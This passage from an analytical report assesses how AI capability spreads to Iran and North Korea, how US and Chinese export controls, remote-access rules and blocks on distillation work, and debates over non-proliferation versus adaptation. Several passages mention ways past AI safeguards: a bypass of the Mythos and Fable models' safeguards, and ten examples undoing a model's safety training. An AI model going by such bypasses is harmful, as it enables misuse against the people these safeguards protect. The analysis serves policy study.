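The war that began on 28 February 2026 makes older evidence even less useful. Strikes can destroy data centres and power stations, and engineers may flee, but there is no dependable figure for how much computing hardware Iran lost. The low estimates below assume that the main sites no longer work, while the high estimates assume that most survived. Iran may lose more, since Vedomosti reported in November that Donald Trump had threatened to resume the bombing after the New Year.

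| Level | Low | Central | High | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign service | None during internet shutdowns | Small groups, until providers ban them | The same, plus Chinese services for large organisations | High |
| Running an open-weight model | Models that fit on one H100 | One copy of Kimi K3 for a small group | Kimi K3 for 10,000 officials | Low |
| Adapting a model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion | Moderate |
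| From-scratch model | None of any use | GPT-3's training compute (3 × 10^23 FLOP) | DeepSeek-V3's training compute | Low |
| Chance of matching the current frontier by the end of 2027 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero | Below 0.1% | High |

The central estimate for running a model is based mainly on price. A cluster of 32 H100s costs about $1 million and could probably reach Iran unnoticed. Training a model from scratch with GPT-3's compute would take 100 H100s running for 90 days. A state-backed university could plausibly obtain these, though that isn't evidence that one has. A single H100 is enough to run the smaller version of GigaChat 4, which has 37 billion parameters, so Iran can still run at least some modern AI despite sanctions on chips.

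### North Korea

The most useful public survey of North Korean AI research is by Hyuk Kim, who reviewed the country's scientific papers and state media for the website 38 North in January 2024. The papers cover subjects such as nuclear reactor safety and the use of reinforcement learning in war games, and some have Chinese co-authors. They show that North Korean researchers know the methods, but experiments of this kind need little hardware. An assessor cannot tell from the papers whether the army owns a cluster that its scientists are not allowed to mention.

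There is no reliable inventory of North Korea's AI chips, and no North Korean language model has a published score from an outside tester. An assessor has to rely on what is known about the country's use of foreign tools, its money and its electricity.

There is good evidence that North Koreans use foreign AI tools. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at large US companies while hiding their identities. Some of these workers live in China and Russia, where they have better internet connections and can rent servers under false names. An estimate that covers only resources inside North Korea would miss some of what the state can use.

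The US Federal Bureau of Investigation blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough on paper to buy 33,000 H100s. Getting that many chips into the country and supplying them with 46 megawatts of steady power would be far harder than finding the money. Both would also attract attention, while a cluster of 32 chips would be much easier to hide.

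| Level | Low | Central | High | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign service | A few teams abroad | Many teams abroad, until providers ban them | The same, plus selected offices at home | High |
| Running an open-weight model | Models that fit on gaming cards | One copy of Kimi K3, on hidden or rented chips | Several dozen copies | Low |
| Adapting a model | A few billion parameters | 30 billion | 700 billion | Low |
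| From-scratch model | Small research models | 10^22 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3's training compute | Low |
| Chance of matching the current frontier by the end of 2027 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero | Below 0.1% | High |

The top of the range for models trained from scratch is more than 300 times the bottom, so the range is almost uninformative. Only the first and last rows are firm enough to support a decision by themselves.

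### Combining the evidence

An assessor should trace each report to its origin before giving it any weight. Gref's hope of buying Chinese chips appears in Reuters, Euronext, Tom's Hardware and www1.ru, but all four reports go back to what he said during one visit. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that Sber will have a large Chinese cluster by the end of 2027, and that Gref would be twice as likely to speak this way if a deal were near. His remark raises the chance to 33%, but counting the four reports as independent evidence would raise it to 80%.

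GigaChat 4's published scores also all come from one source, Sber's technical report, however many news sites repeat them. Sber also supplied the figure of 32 H100s on MERA's site, but it had little reason to invent a figure that reveals a breach of sanctions. The data on Indian shipments comes from a separate source, and errors in it would not affect the calculation from the weights. The two methods give compatible numbers of chips, which justifies more confidence in the central estimate than either method would alone.

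A lack of news is stronger evidence that nothing happened when the actor would have wanted, or been forced, to disclose it. Sber publishes its models and presents them at an annual conference. If there was a 10% chance that it finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and an 80% chance that it would have announced such a run by now, the lack of an announcement lowers the 10% to about 2%. North Korea makes no such announcements, so a lack of news about its chips barely changes the estimate.

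Officials' statements of intent are weak evidence of what their institutions will or won't do. According to Euronext, the Sber executive Alexander Vedyakhin said in 2026 that models had reached a "saturation point" in their number of parameters and that compression was the next step. But Sber's next flagship model was its largest yet.

An assessor should write down in advance which observations would change the estimates, and in which direction.

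| Observation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| An independent tester scores GigaChat 4 far below Sber's figures on tests with secret questions | Russia's lag rises towards 24 months |
| GigaChat 3's weights turn out to be measurably similar to DeepSeek-V3's | GigaChat 3 drops out of the compute total, and Sber's other claims need checking again |
| A Russian developer publishes a model that took more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP | The central estimate of Russia's chips rises well above 10,000 |
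| Customs or company records show tens of thousands of Huawei training chips going to Russia | A run of 10^26 FLOP becomes likely within about a year |
| Chinese companies stop publishing weights | Yandex, Iran and North Korea fall further behind every month; Sber is less affected |
| Iran publishes weights and token counts for its platform's model | The from-scratch estimate can rest on a calculation like the one for Sber |
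| Satellite images show working cooling, or ruins, at Iran's main data centres | The range for running models narrows |
| A North Korean paper describes training on hundreds of chips, or a cloud company traces a large rental to the state | The central estimates for adapting and training models rise |

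## Matching export controls to the ways capability spreads

US sanctions stopped Sber from legally buying H100s, but Sber still got access to at least 32 of them and trained GigaChat 4. Sanctions also could not stop Russians from downloading Kimi K3. Each export control restricts only some of the routes by which capability spreads, so an actor that loses one route may still have others. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

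| Route | Main control | Who must comply | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | US export licences since October 2022 | Chip makers, exporters and resellers worldwide | China has fewer and slower chips than the United States |
| Smuggling chips | The same licences, plus prosecutions and new licences for five countries | Exporters, resellers, customs agencies | Hundreds of thousands of chips probably still reached China |
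| Renting compute | US rule of November 2026 | Chip sellers and data-centre operators | Sellers are turning away Chinese business; effect on models unknown |
| Using closed models | Orders to individual developers | The developer | Complete while an order lasts |
| Distillation | Providers' own blocks | Users, by contract | Disputed |
| Open weights | None once they are public | Nobody | None |
| Published research | None | Nobody | None |

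### Bought and smuggled chips

The United States announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They block Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report by the US think tank CSIS. The United States also claims legal authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a reseller in Singapore may need a US licence for a chip made in Taiwan.

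CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that, in the first version of the export controls, officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining many slower chips, and that they relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips. A manufacturer could evade that limit by understating the speed or selling chips with adjustable settings.

The rules now measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 at 8-bit precision has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

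In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls on chip sales to China. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and slower chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second to qualify, and the US government takes a 25% fee. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and qualifies, while the B200, at more than 35,000, does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

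China has received about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. Effective export controls would produce that pattern, but some of it would exist anyway because US companies also spend far more on data centres. The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the frontier.

Smuggling further weakens export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Since November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be transit points. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS also threatens countries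 that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

Smugglers can respond by routing chips through other countries. India is not on the list, even though an Indian company reportedly sent Russia more than a thousand AI servers in 2024. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States itself is the largest source of re-exported chips, but they share the detailed evidence only with paying subscribers. If they are right, requiring licences for five other countries would not cover the main route.

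The new pressure may at least produce better data. Malaysia, which does not require data centres to disclose their users, said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박지은, 2026).

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The broadest US attempt to control several routes at once never took effect. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into three tiers:

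| Tier | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Largely free of licences |
| Most other countries | Limits on total imported computing power, with an exception for small quantities |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

It was also the first US control on model weights. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The control did not cover open weights.

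A fixed compute threshold is a poor proxy for capability. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 used five times the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while GPT-5, which scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, used two-thirds of it. The threshold would also have covered less each year. If better methods cut compute requirements threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 would take about 10^25 two years later.

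Allies in the middle tier criticised the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the framework and removed the special classification for closed weights. The general legal authority remains, and officials used it against a single company in June 2026.

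### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

For years, an actor that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent them. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS filed a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule controls the chips in the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts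 more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H100's TPP gives about 760 H100s.

| Use | H100-equivalents | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | 32 | 4% |
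| Fitting Kimi K3 into memory for full post-training | 560 | 74% |
| Matching DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 90 days | 1,100 | 1.4 times |
| A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 33,000 | 43 times |
| Tencent's reported contract in Japan | 37,500 | 49 times |

The rule therefore restricts training near the frontier but not small-scale inference. An actor willing to train for longer could still do a lot below the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s supply almost 10^25 FLOP in a year, about twice the compute used to train GigaChat 4. Other sanctions still restrict business with countries such as Iran and North Korea, whatever the size of the rental.

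A customer might also rent smaller blocks from unrelated operators and train one model across them with a method such as DiLoCo. BIS adds data centres together if they are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. BIS or a court may have to decide whether a customer's own software could link unrelated data centres in that sense.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. That matters for a company like ByteDance, which needs chips for both recommendations and language models. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so details may change.

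Operators must now find out who owns their customers, and a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips also needs a licence. Oracle's project for ByteDance in Malaysia shows how the two new requirements differ. As an American company, Oracle can avoid the country licence by meeting the reporting conditions, but it still needs an end-use licence if it supplies ByteDance with more than the threshold for language models.

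One gap is inside the United States, where Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it was not yet law in early December.

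### What happened in the rule's first weeks

The market reacted more strongly than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. Nvidia itself had limited Chinese firms to about half of a provider's business. Owners put thousands of B300s up for sale, and rental prices for the chip fell by about 7% in a month. Nvidia reportedly also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries.

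AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) attributes a count of $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business to SemiAnalysis. That is about ten times the value of Tencent's contract. But delayed business can resume once BIS grants licences, and sellers may become less cautious when they understand the rule better. A 7% fall in prices is also small enough to have other causes, such as new chips coming onto the market. If the fall lasts, it will make renting slightly cheaper for universities and countries outside the embargo.

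By a rough calculation, the rule could slow China by a few months. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented abroad. Losing every rented chip would cut the total by a factor of about 1.6. If methods improve threefold a year, they would make up for that in five months. If they improve tenfold a year, it would take two and a half. The actual loss should be smaller, because Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold, apply for licences and buy H200s. It could be larger for a company that did most of its training abroad.

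### Withdrawing closed models

A government can cut off access to a closed model far more completely than access to chips, because users never hold the model's weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter covered access to the Mythos and Fable models by any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The department reportedly acted because of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

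A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards.

The order worked immediately, but it affected allied governments as much as rivals, and it did not cover other developers' models. Four days after the first letter, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2, which trailed Fable 5 by nine points on the Artificial Analysis index. A foreign customer who lost access to Fable could soon run a somewhat weaker model that the US government could not switch off by sending a letter.

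Woodward and Rogoyski say the order was the first to enforce export controls against access to a running model. It stretched the older doctrine that using software on an American server is not an export. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models they might lose overnight. Other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their strongest systems, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Assessors should therefore treat access to the best US models as conditional, even for US allies.

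### Blocks on distillation and the delayed Chinese models

Providers of closed models try to stop distillation by detecting and blocking suspicious requests. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). An earlier count attributed about 45 million exchanges to four Chinese companies. The rise could mean more copying, better detection or a longer counting period, so it does not measure how well the blocks work.

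The same article describes three signs that US measures are slowing Chinese developers:

- Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Blocks on distillation had already held it up, and the new chip rule could push it into 2027.
- Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.
- DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that their lag behind US models could grow from between three and six months to nine if they lost all access to distillation.

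The article names no source for the delay to GLM-5.5, and the timing makes the chip rule a less likely cause. The rule took effect on 19 November and gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. A model due out that month should have been nearly finished by then. The rule could still delay the last stages of training, or leave Z.ai without enough chips to serve the model to customers.

GLM-5.5's delay could also have ordinary causes. The model is four times the size of GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released instead, and large training runs often go wrong. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, and a stronger successor could need a longer review. Suppose half of all models this ambitious would miss their planned month without new controls, and 80% would miss it with them. An assessor who started with even odds that the controls matter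 should raise that probability only to about 62% after seeing the delay.

Moonshot is a partial counterexample. Anthropic had named Moonshot among the companies whose requests it blocked, but Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and the model had the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot may have collected its data before the blocks tightened. If so, the effect of the blocks would appear only in its next model.

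The cancelled deal is better evidence about rented compute because it involves a specific contract. At $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent 5,700 to 7,600 chips for a year, far above the new threshold. But Moonshot could have cancelled because of the price, or found chips elsewhere.

DeepSeek's estimate is a forecast for a complete cut-off, which no provider has achieved. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier accusations, which attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, though the company may rely on other providers' models or on data that resellers collect. Measured lags that approach nine months during 2027 for companies that depended on distillation, but change little for the others, would be much stronger evidence than any single late release.

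### Why nobody can recall published weights

Export controls work by stopping transfers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the transfers have already happened, and each recipient can make perfect copies. To remove Kimi K3 from use, governments would have to find and delete every copy, including those on offline machines in countries unwilling to cooperate.

The closest precedent is encryption. During the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies could not freely sell it abroad. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. AI methods can spread in similar ways, because US export rules generally exempt published research and researchers take unpublished methods with them when they move abroad. But encryption software ran on any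 computer, while the largest open-weight models need at least one server of advanced chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people an actor serves with Kimi K3, but they are unlikely to keep a determined state from getting the few dozen chips needed to run one copy.

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The effect of such limits would depend on who had to follow them.

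| Restriction | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A US ban on hosting or using Chinese weights | Keep them out of US agencies and most US products; remove them from American download sites | Stop anyone abroad from using copies or foreign download sites |
| A US licence before American developers publish weights | Keep a dangerous new American model closed | Bind Chinese developers, who publish the strongest weights |
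| A Chinese licence before Chinese developers publish weights | Cut off most of the strongest new open-weight models | Affect models that are already public |
| A compulsory delay before publication | Give defenders time to fix security flaws | Prevent the spread afterwards |

A US ban on Chinese models would also be difficult to define. Some American companies, including Microsoft, have adapted these models or built products on them. If the ban covered adaptations, these companies would have to replace the models their products use. Otherwise, a company could fine-tune a Chinese model slightly and release it under an American name.

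### China's planned controls

In October 2026, China was reportedly planning to control exports of its best models. These controls could restrict more than an American ban on the same models, because Beijing has authority over the companies that decide whether to publish them. Their effect would depend on whether they covered new weights, foreign customers of Chinese online services, or both. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the reports, so the controls either were not yet in force or did not cover that release.

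Beijing has reasons both to restrict open-weight releases and to keep allowing them. Open weights win Chinese developers users abroad, including governments that want an alternative in case the United States cuts them off. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing's calculation could change, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

Countries that rely on Chinese weights would lose nothing on the first day if they had stored copies and the chips to run them. They would then fall behind as the frontier advanced. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. Without a successor, a country that depended on it would be 15 months behind a year later, minus whatever its engineers could gain through post-training. Switching to another country's open-weight models would only partly help, because Mistral Large 4, among the strongest from outside China,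 trailed several Chinese models when it was released.

A country that uses Kimi through Moonshot's service would be more exposed, because China could end that access as quickly as the United States ended access to Fable. An assessor should record whether an actor has the model weights or only an account, and which government can stop its next upgrade.

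## Judging whether non-proliferation can work

Non-proliferation policy is meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Export controls can slow that spread but not reverse it. The dispute is over how long controls can delay the spread, and whether governments should use that time to tighten restrictions or to build defences.

### How falling costs weaken a control

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) describes each actor as weighing what a capability is worth to it against what it would cost to acquire. Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as chips improve, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, even if policy stays the same.

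Governments will tolerate only some of these actors having the capability, so the number they must keep out grows. Sytsma concludes that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The steps of the argument suggest the following reading:

- The cost keeps falling, so more actors want the capability.
- Demand exceeds the access that governments are prepared to tolerate.
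- The burden of enforcement exceeds what the regime can sustain.

On this reading, governments have little influence over the long-run fall in cost, which depends on research and chipmaking around the world. But they can build defences that make wider access tolerable and choose enforcement methods that stay cheap as the number of actors grows.

The table is an illustration with assumed rates, not a result from Sytsma's report. It uses the same logarithmic formula used to calculate the waiting time for an actor short of chips.

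| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Delay from a control that triples the cost | Time for a $1 billion capability to fall to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 5.7 months | 3 years |

The delay happens only once. If costs fall threefold a year, a government that wants a second year has to triple the cost again.

Such controls mainly affect actors for whom the capability is only just worth its price. Suppose a control raises the price from $10 million to $30 million. An actor that values the capability at $20 million then has to wait about four months for the price to fall that far. A state that values it at $1 billion still buys it immediately, and a criminal group that values it at $1 million would not have bought it at either price.

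The method of enforcement matters more as demand grows. Suppose ten actors want a capability at first, and the number triples whenever its cost falls to a third. If the cost falls to a third every year, 270 actors will want it after three years. A regime that inspects each of them would then need 27 times as many inspectors. A regime that relies on location checks, which a few manufacturers build into every chip, would need far fewer extra staff, though somebody would still have to investigate the chips that fail to respond.

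Sytsma expects controls to delay proliferation for a limited time, and recommends using that time to develop defences and to control the other things an attacker needs. Wessner (2026) similarly concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that chip controls on China can delay its progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

### The case for non-proliferation

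In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that AI will help terrorists engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. They propose deterrence to manage rivalry between the great powers, and reserve non-proliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Every government has reason to fear these actors, so the United States and China could cooperate against them while competing in other ways.

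The proposal has three parts, each modelled on an existing control:

| Part | Existing control | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Tracking fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons | Knowing where high-end chips are, stopping smugglers, checking that owners really scrap old chips |
| Information security | Protection of other sensitive information | Guarding the weights of the most advanced models against theft |
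| AI security | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Technical measures that detect and prevent malicious use |

Security against theft, safeguards against misuse, and compute security could all work for a closed model. The first two mostly disappear with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to undo a model's safety training. Compute security still applies, but it is unlikely to keep a determined group from getting the few dozen chips that Kimi K3 needs.

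Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that governments should stop dangerous weights from being published. That would require cooperation from China, whose companies publish the strongest open weights. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that the US and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in such models. But the American plan he describes was meant to protect investment in US models, not to stop terrorists. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. A shared interest in principle is therefore weak evidence that the two governments will agree on which weights to withhold.

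### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former OpenAI board member, replies to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she thinks a serious attempt to prevent access indefinitely would fail and threaten civil liberties.

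Her argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are most advanced at the time. These models need ever more compute, so governments can concentrate on a few huge clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching that level gets cheaper every year, and terrorist misuse is a problem of this kind.

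Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become both more invasive and less effective.

She proposes treating the gap between the frontier and wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include helping power and water operators improve their security, using the best models for defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and building capacity to make vaccines quickly. She presents these as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

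Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models with new dangerous capabilities, a step Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting such capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biological tasks, so that work on defences starts sooner.

The buffer's length depends on the attacker's hardware. Based on the measured lags, it is roughly four to ten months for a group with a few servers, and perhaps up to two years for someone with one gaming card. GLM-5.3's attacks on unpatched Firefox browsers suggest that this may be too short. Toner accepts that possibility, and also accepts that the defences may be too difficult and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much more dangerous. She still expects more from preparation than from restricting access, because many institutions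 can prepare without waiting for an international agreement.

Some people object that keeping the best models out of attackers' hands would be enough, because defenders will always have better ones. Toner thinks this advantage will help in some cases. But even if defenders have stronger models, a hospital's staff still have to replace old systems and install updates to make it secure, which can take years.

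The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on denying access may divert funds and political attention from patching and resilience. This is plausible but not inevitable, since a licensing office and a hospital's IT department usually have separate budgets.

Toner also finds that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. She disagrees with them mostly about what to call this approach, and her substantive disagreement is with those who want to block access indefinitely. Her argument does not cover the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she is much less confident that adaptation would work.

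### Whether restrictions push users beyond oversight

Another objection, from Gomes, is that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk instead of reducing it. He expects people to use unapproved tools through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI.

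His evidence is suggestive but indirect, because it doesn't measure what happens when a government restricts model weights. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that some buyers evade controls on hardware. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools, which shows how poorly an employer's ban works on office staff.

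The closest real test was the US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Lawfare presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 within days as the market's response, and adds that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Because such models take longer than a few days to build, the releases are good evidence that substitutes already existed, but they don't show that the order caused them. To measure displacement, researchers would need to know how many Fable customers switched to open-weight models and whether they switched back in July.

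*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), from the website Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal of the order as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. But officials may instead have reversed the order because Anthropic had agreed to the stronger safeguards they wanted.

Gomes wants safeguards in the hardware rather than unrestricted release. He proposes, for example, chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing and that limit large workloads without such proof. Weights could then circulate while inspectors monitor the chips. He acknowledges the problem of older hardware, which is large because millions of chips are already in use. Limits on large workloads would also miss small changes to a model. If ten examples and a few cents of computation can remove a model's safeguards, as in the case he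 describes, no such limit will catch it. Hardware controls are therefore better suited to detecting large training runs or mass deployment than to stopping one person from altering a model.

### Whom a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns the arguments of both sides into a mathematical model. Withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency may steal the weights, copy the model through distillation or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may be unable to do any of these.

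Commey assumes that members of each group find a substitute at a constant average rate, λ, so the chance that a member still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In his main example, capable adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year of restriction, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. Immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of capable adversaries, as Gomes's argument suggests. But it would also help opportunists, such as minor criminals, who have hardly any other way to get the capability and so would gain almost all of it from the release.

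The same model can test Toner's buffer. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. The head start is useful only if the defenders put protection in place before the weights become public and before adversaries find a substitute:

chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × window))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and the window is in years. The table uses Commey's figure for adversaries, λ = 0.95.

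| Average time defenders need | Length of window | Chance that protection is ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 62% |
| 5 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 5 months | 6 months | 60% |
| 5 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 26% |

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. By this calculation, that could be enough for a browser maker that fixes flaws quickly, but would do little for organisations that need months. Defenders who need five months never have more than a 72% chance of success, however long the weights are held back, because adversaries may find a substitute first.

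Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards gave the best result in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When he widened the range of assumptions, permanent control rose to 32%, almost level with safeguarded release. The conditions that favor each policy are more useful than the totals. Permanent control does best when opportunists would cause severe harm and capable adversaries have few substitutes, while open release does better when many independent defenders would make real use of the model.

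All the rates in the model are illustrative. To apply the model to a real release, officials would have to estimate how soon each group could get a substitute, and they could start from the lag measurements. They would also need to know how fast defenders deploy fixes, which they could measure from past security updates.

### Proposed international agreements

If one government's controls only delay the spread of frontier AI, several governments acting together might delay it longer. Belfield (2024) borrows from two nuclear institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects facilities. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them.

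An International AI Agency would share the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate large training runs. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that pass those checks import advanced chips. Manufacturers would first give every chip an identity number in a common registry. Owners would then record each transfer, and auditors would check chips at random. Later chips would have built-in monitoring features.

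Belfield is optimistic mainly because very few companies can make advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He admits that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites reduced the need for huge clusters. Both are already happening to some degree. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, came close to matching OpenAI's o3 with a small fraction of the 10^26 FLOP at which Belfield expects special scrutiny to begin. The plan is therefore better at controlling who develops the most advanced models than at preventing others from developing similar ones later.

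Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something much stricter. They want to prevent AI far more capable than humans, which they believe could cause human extinction, until researchers know how to make it safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
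|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
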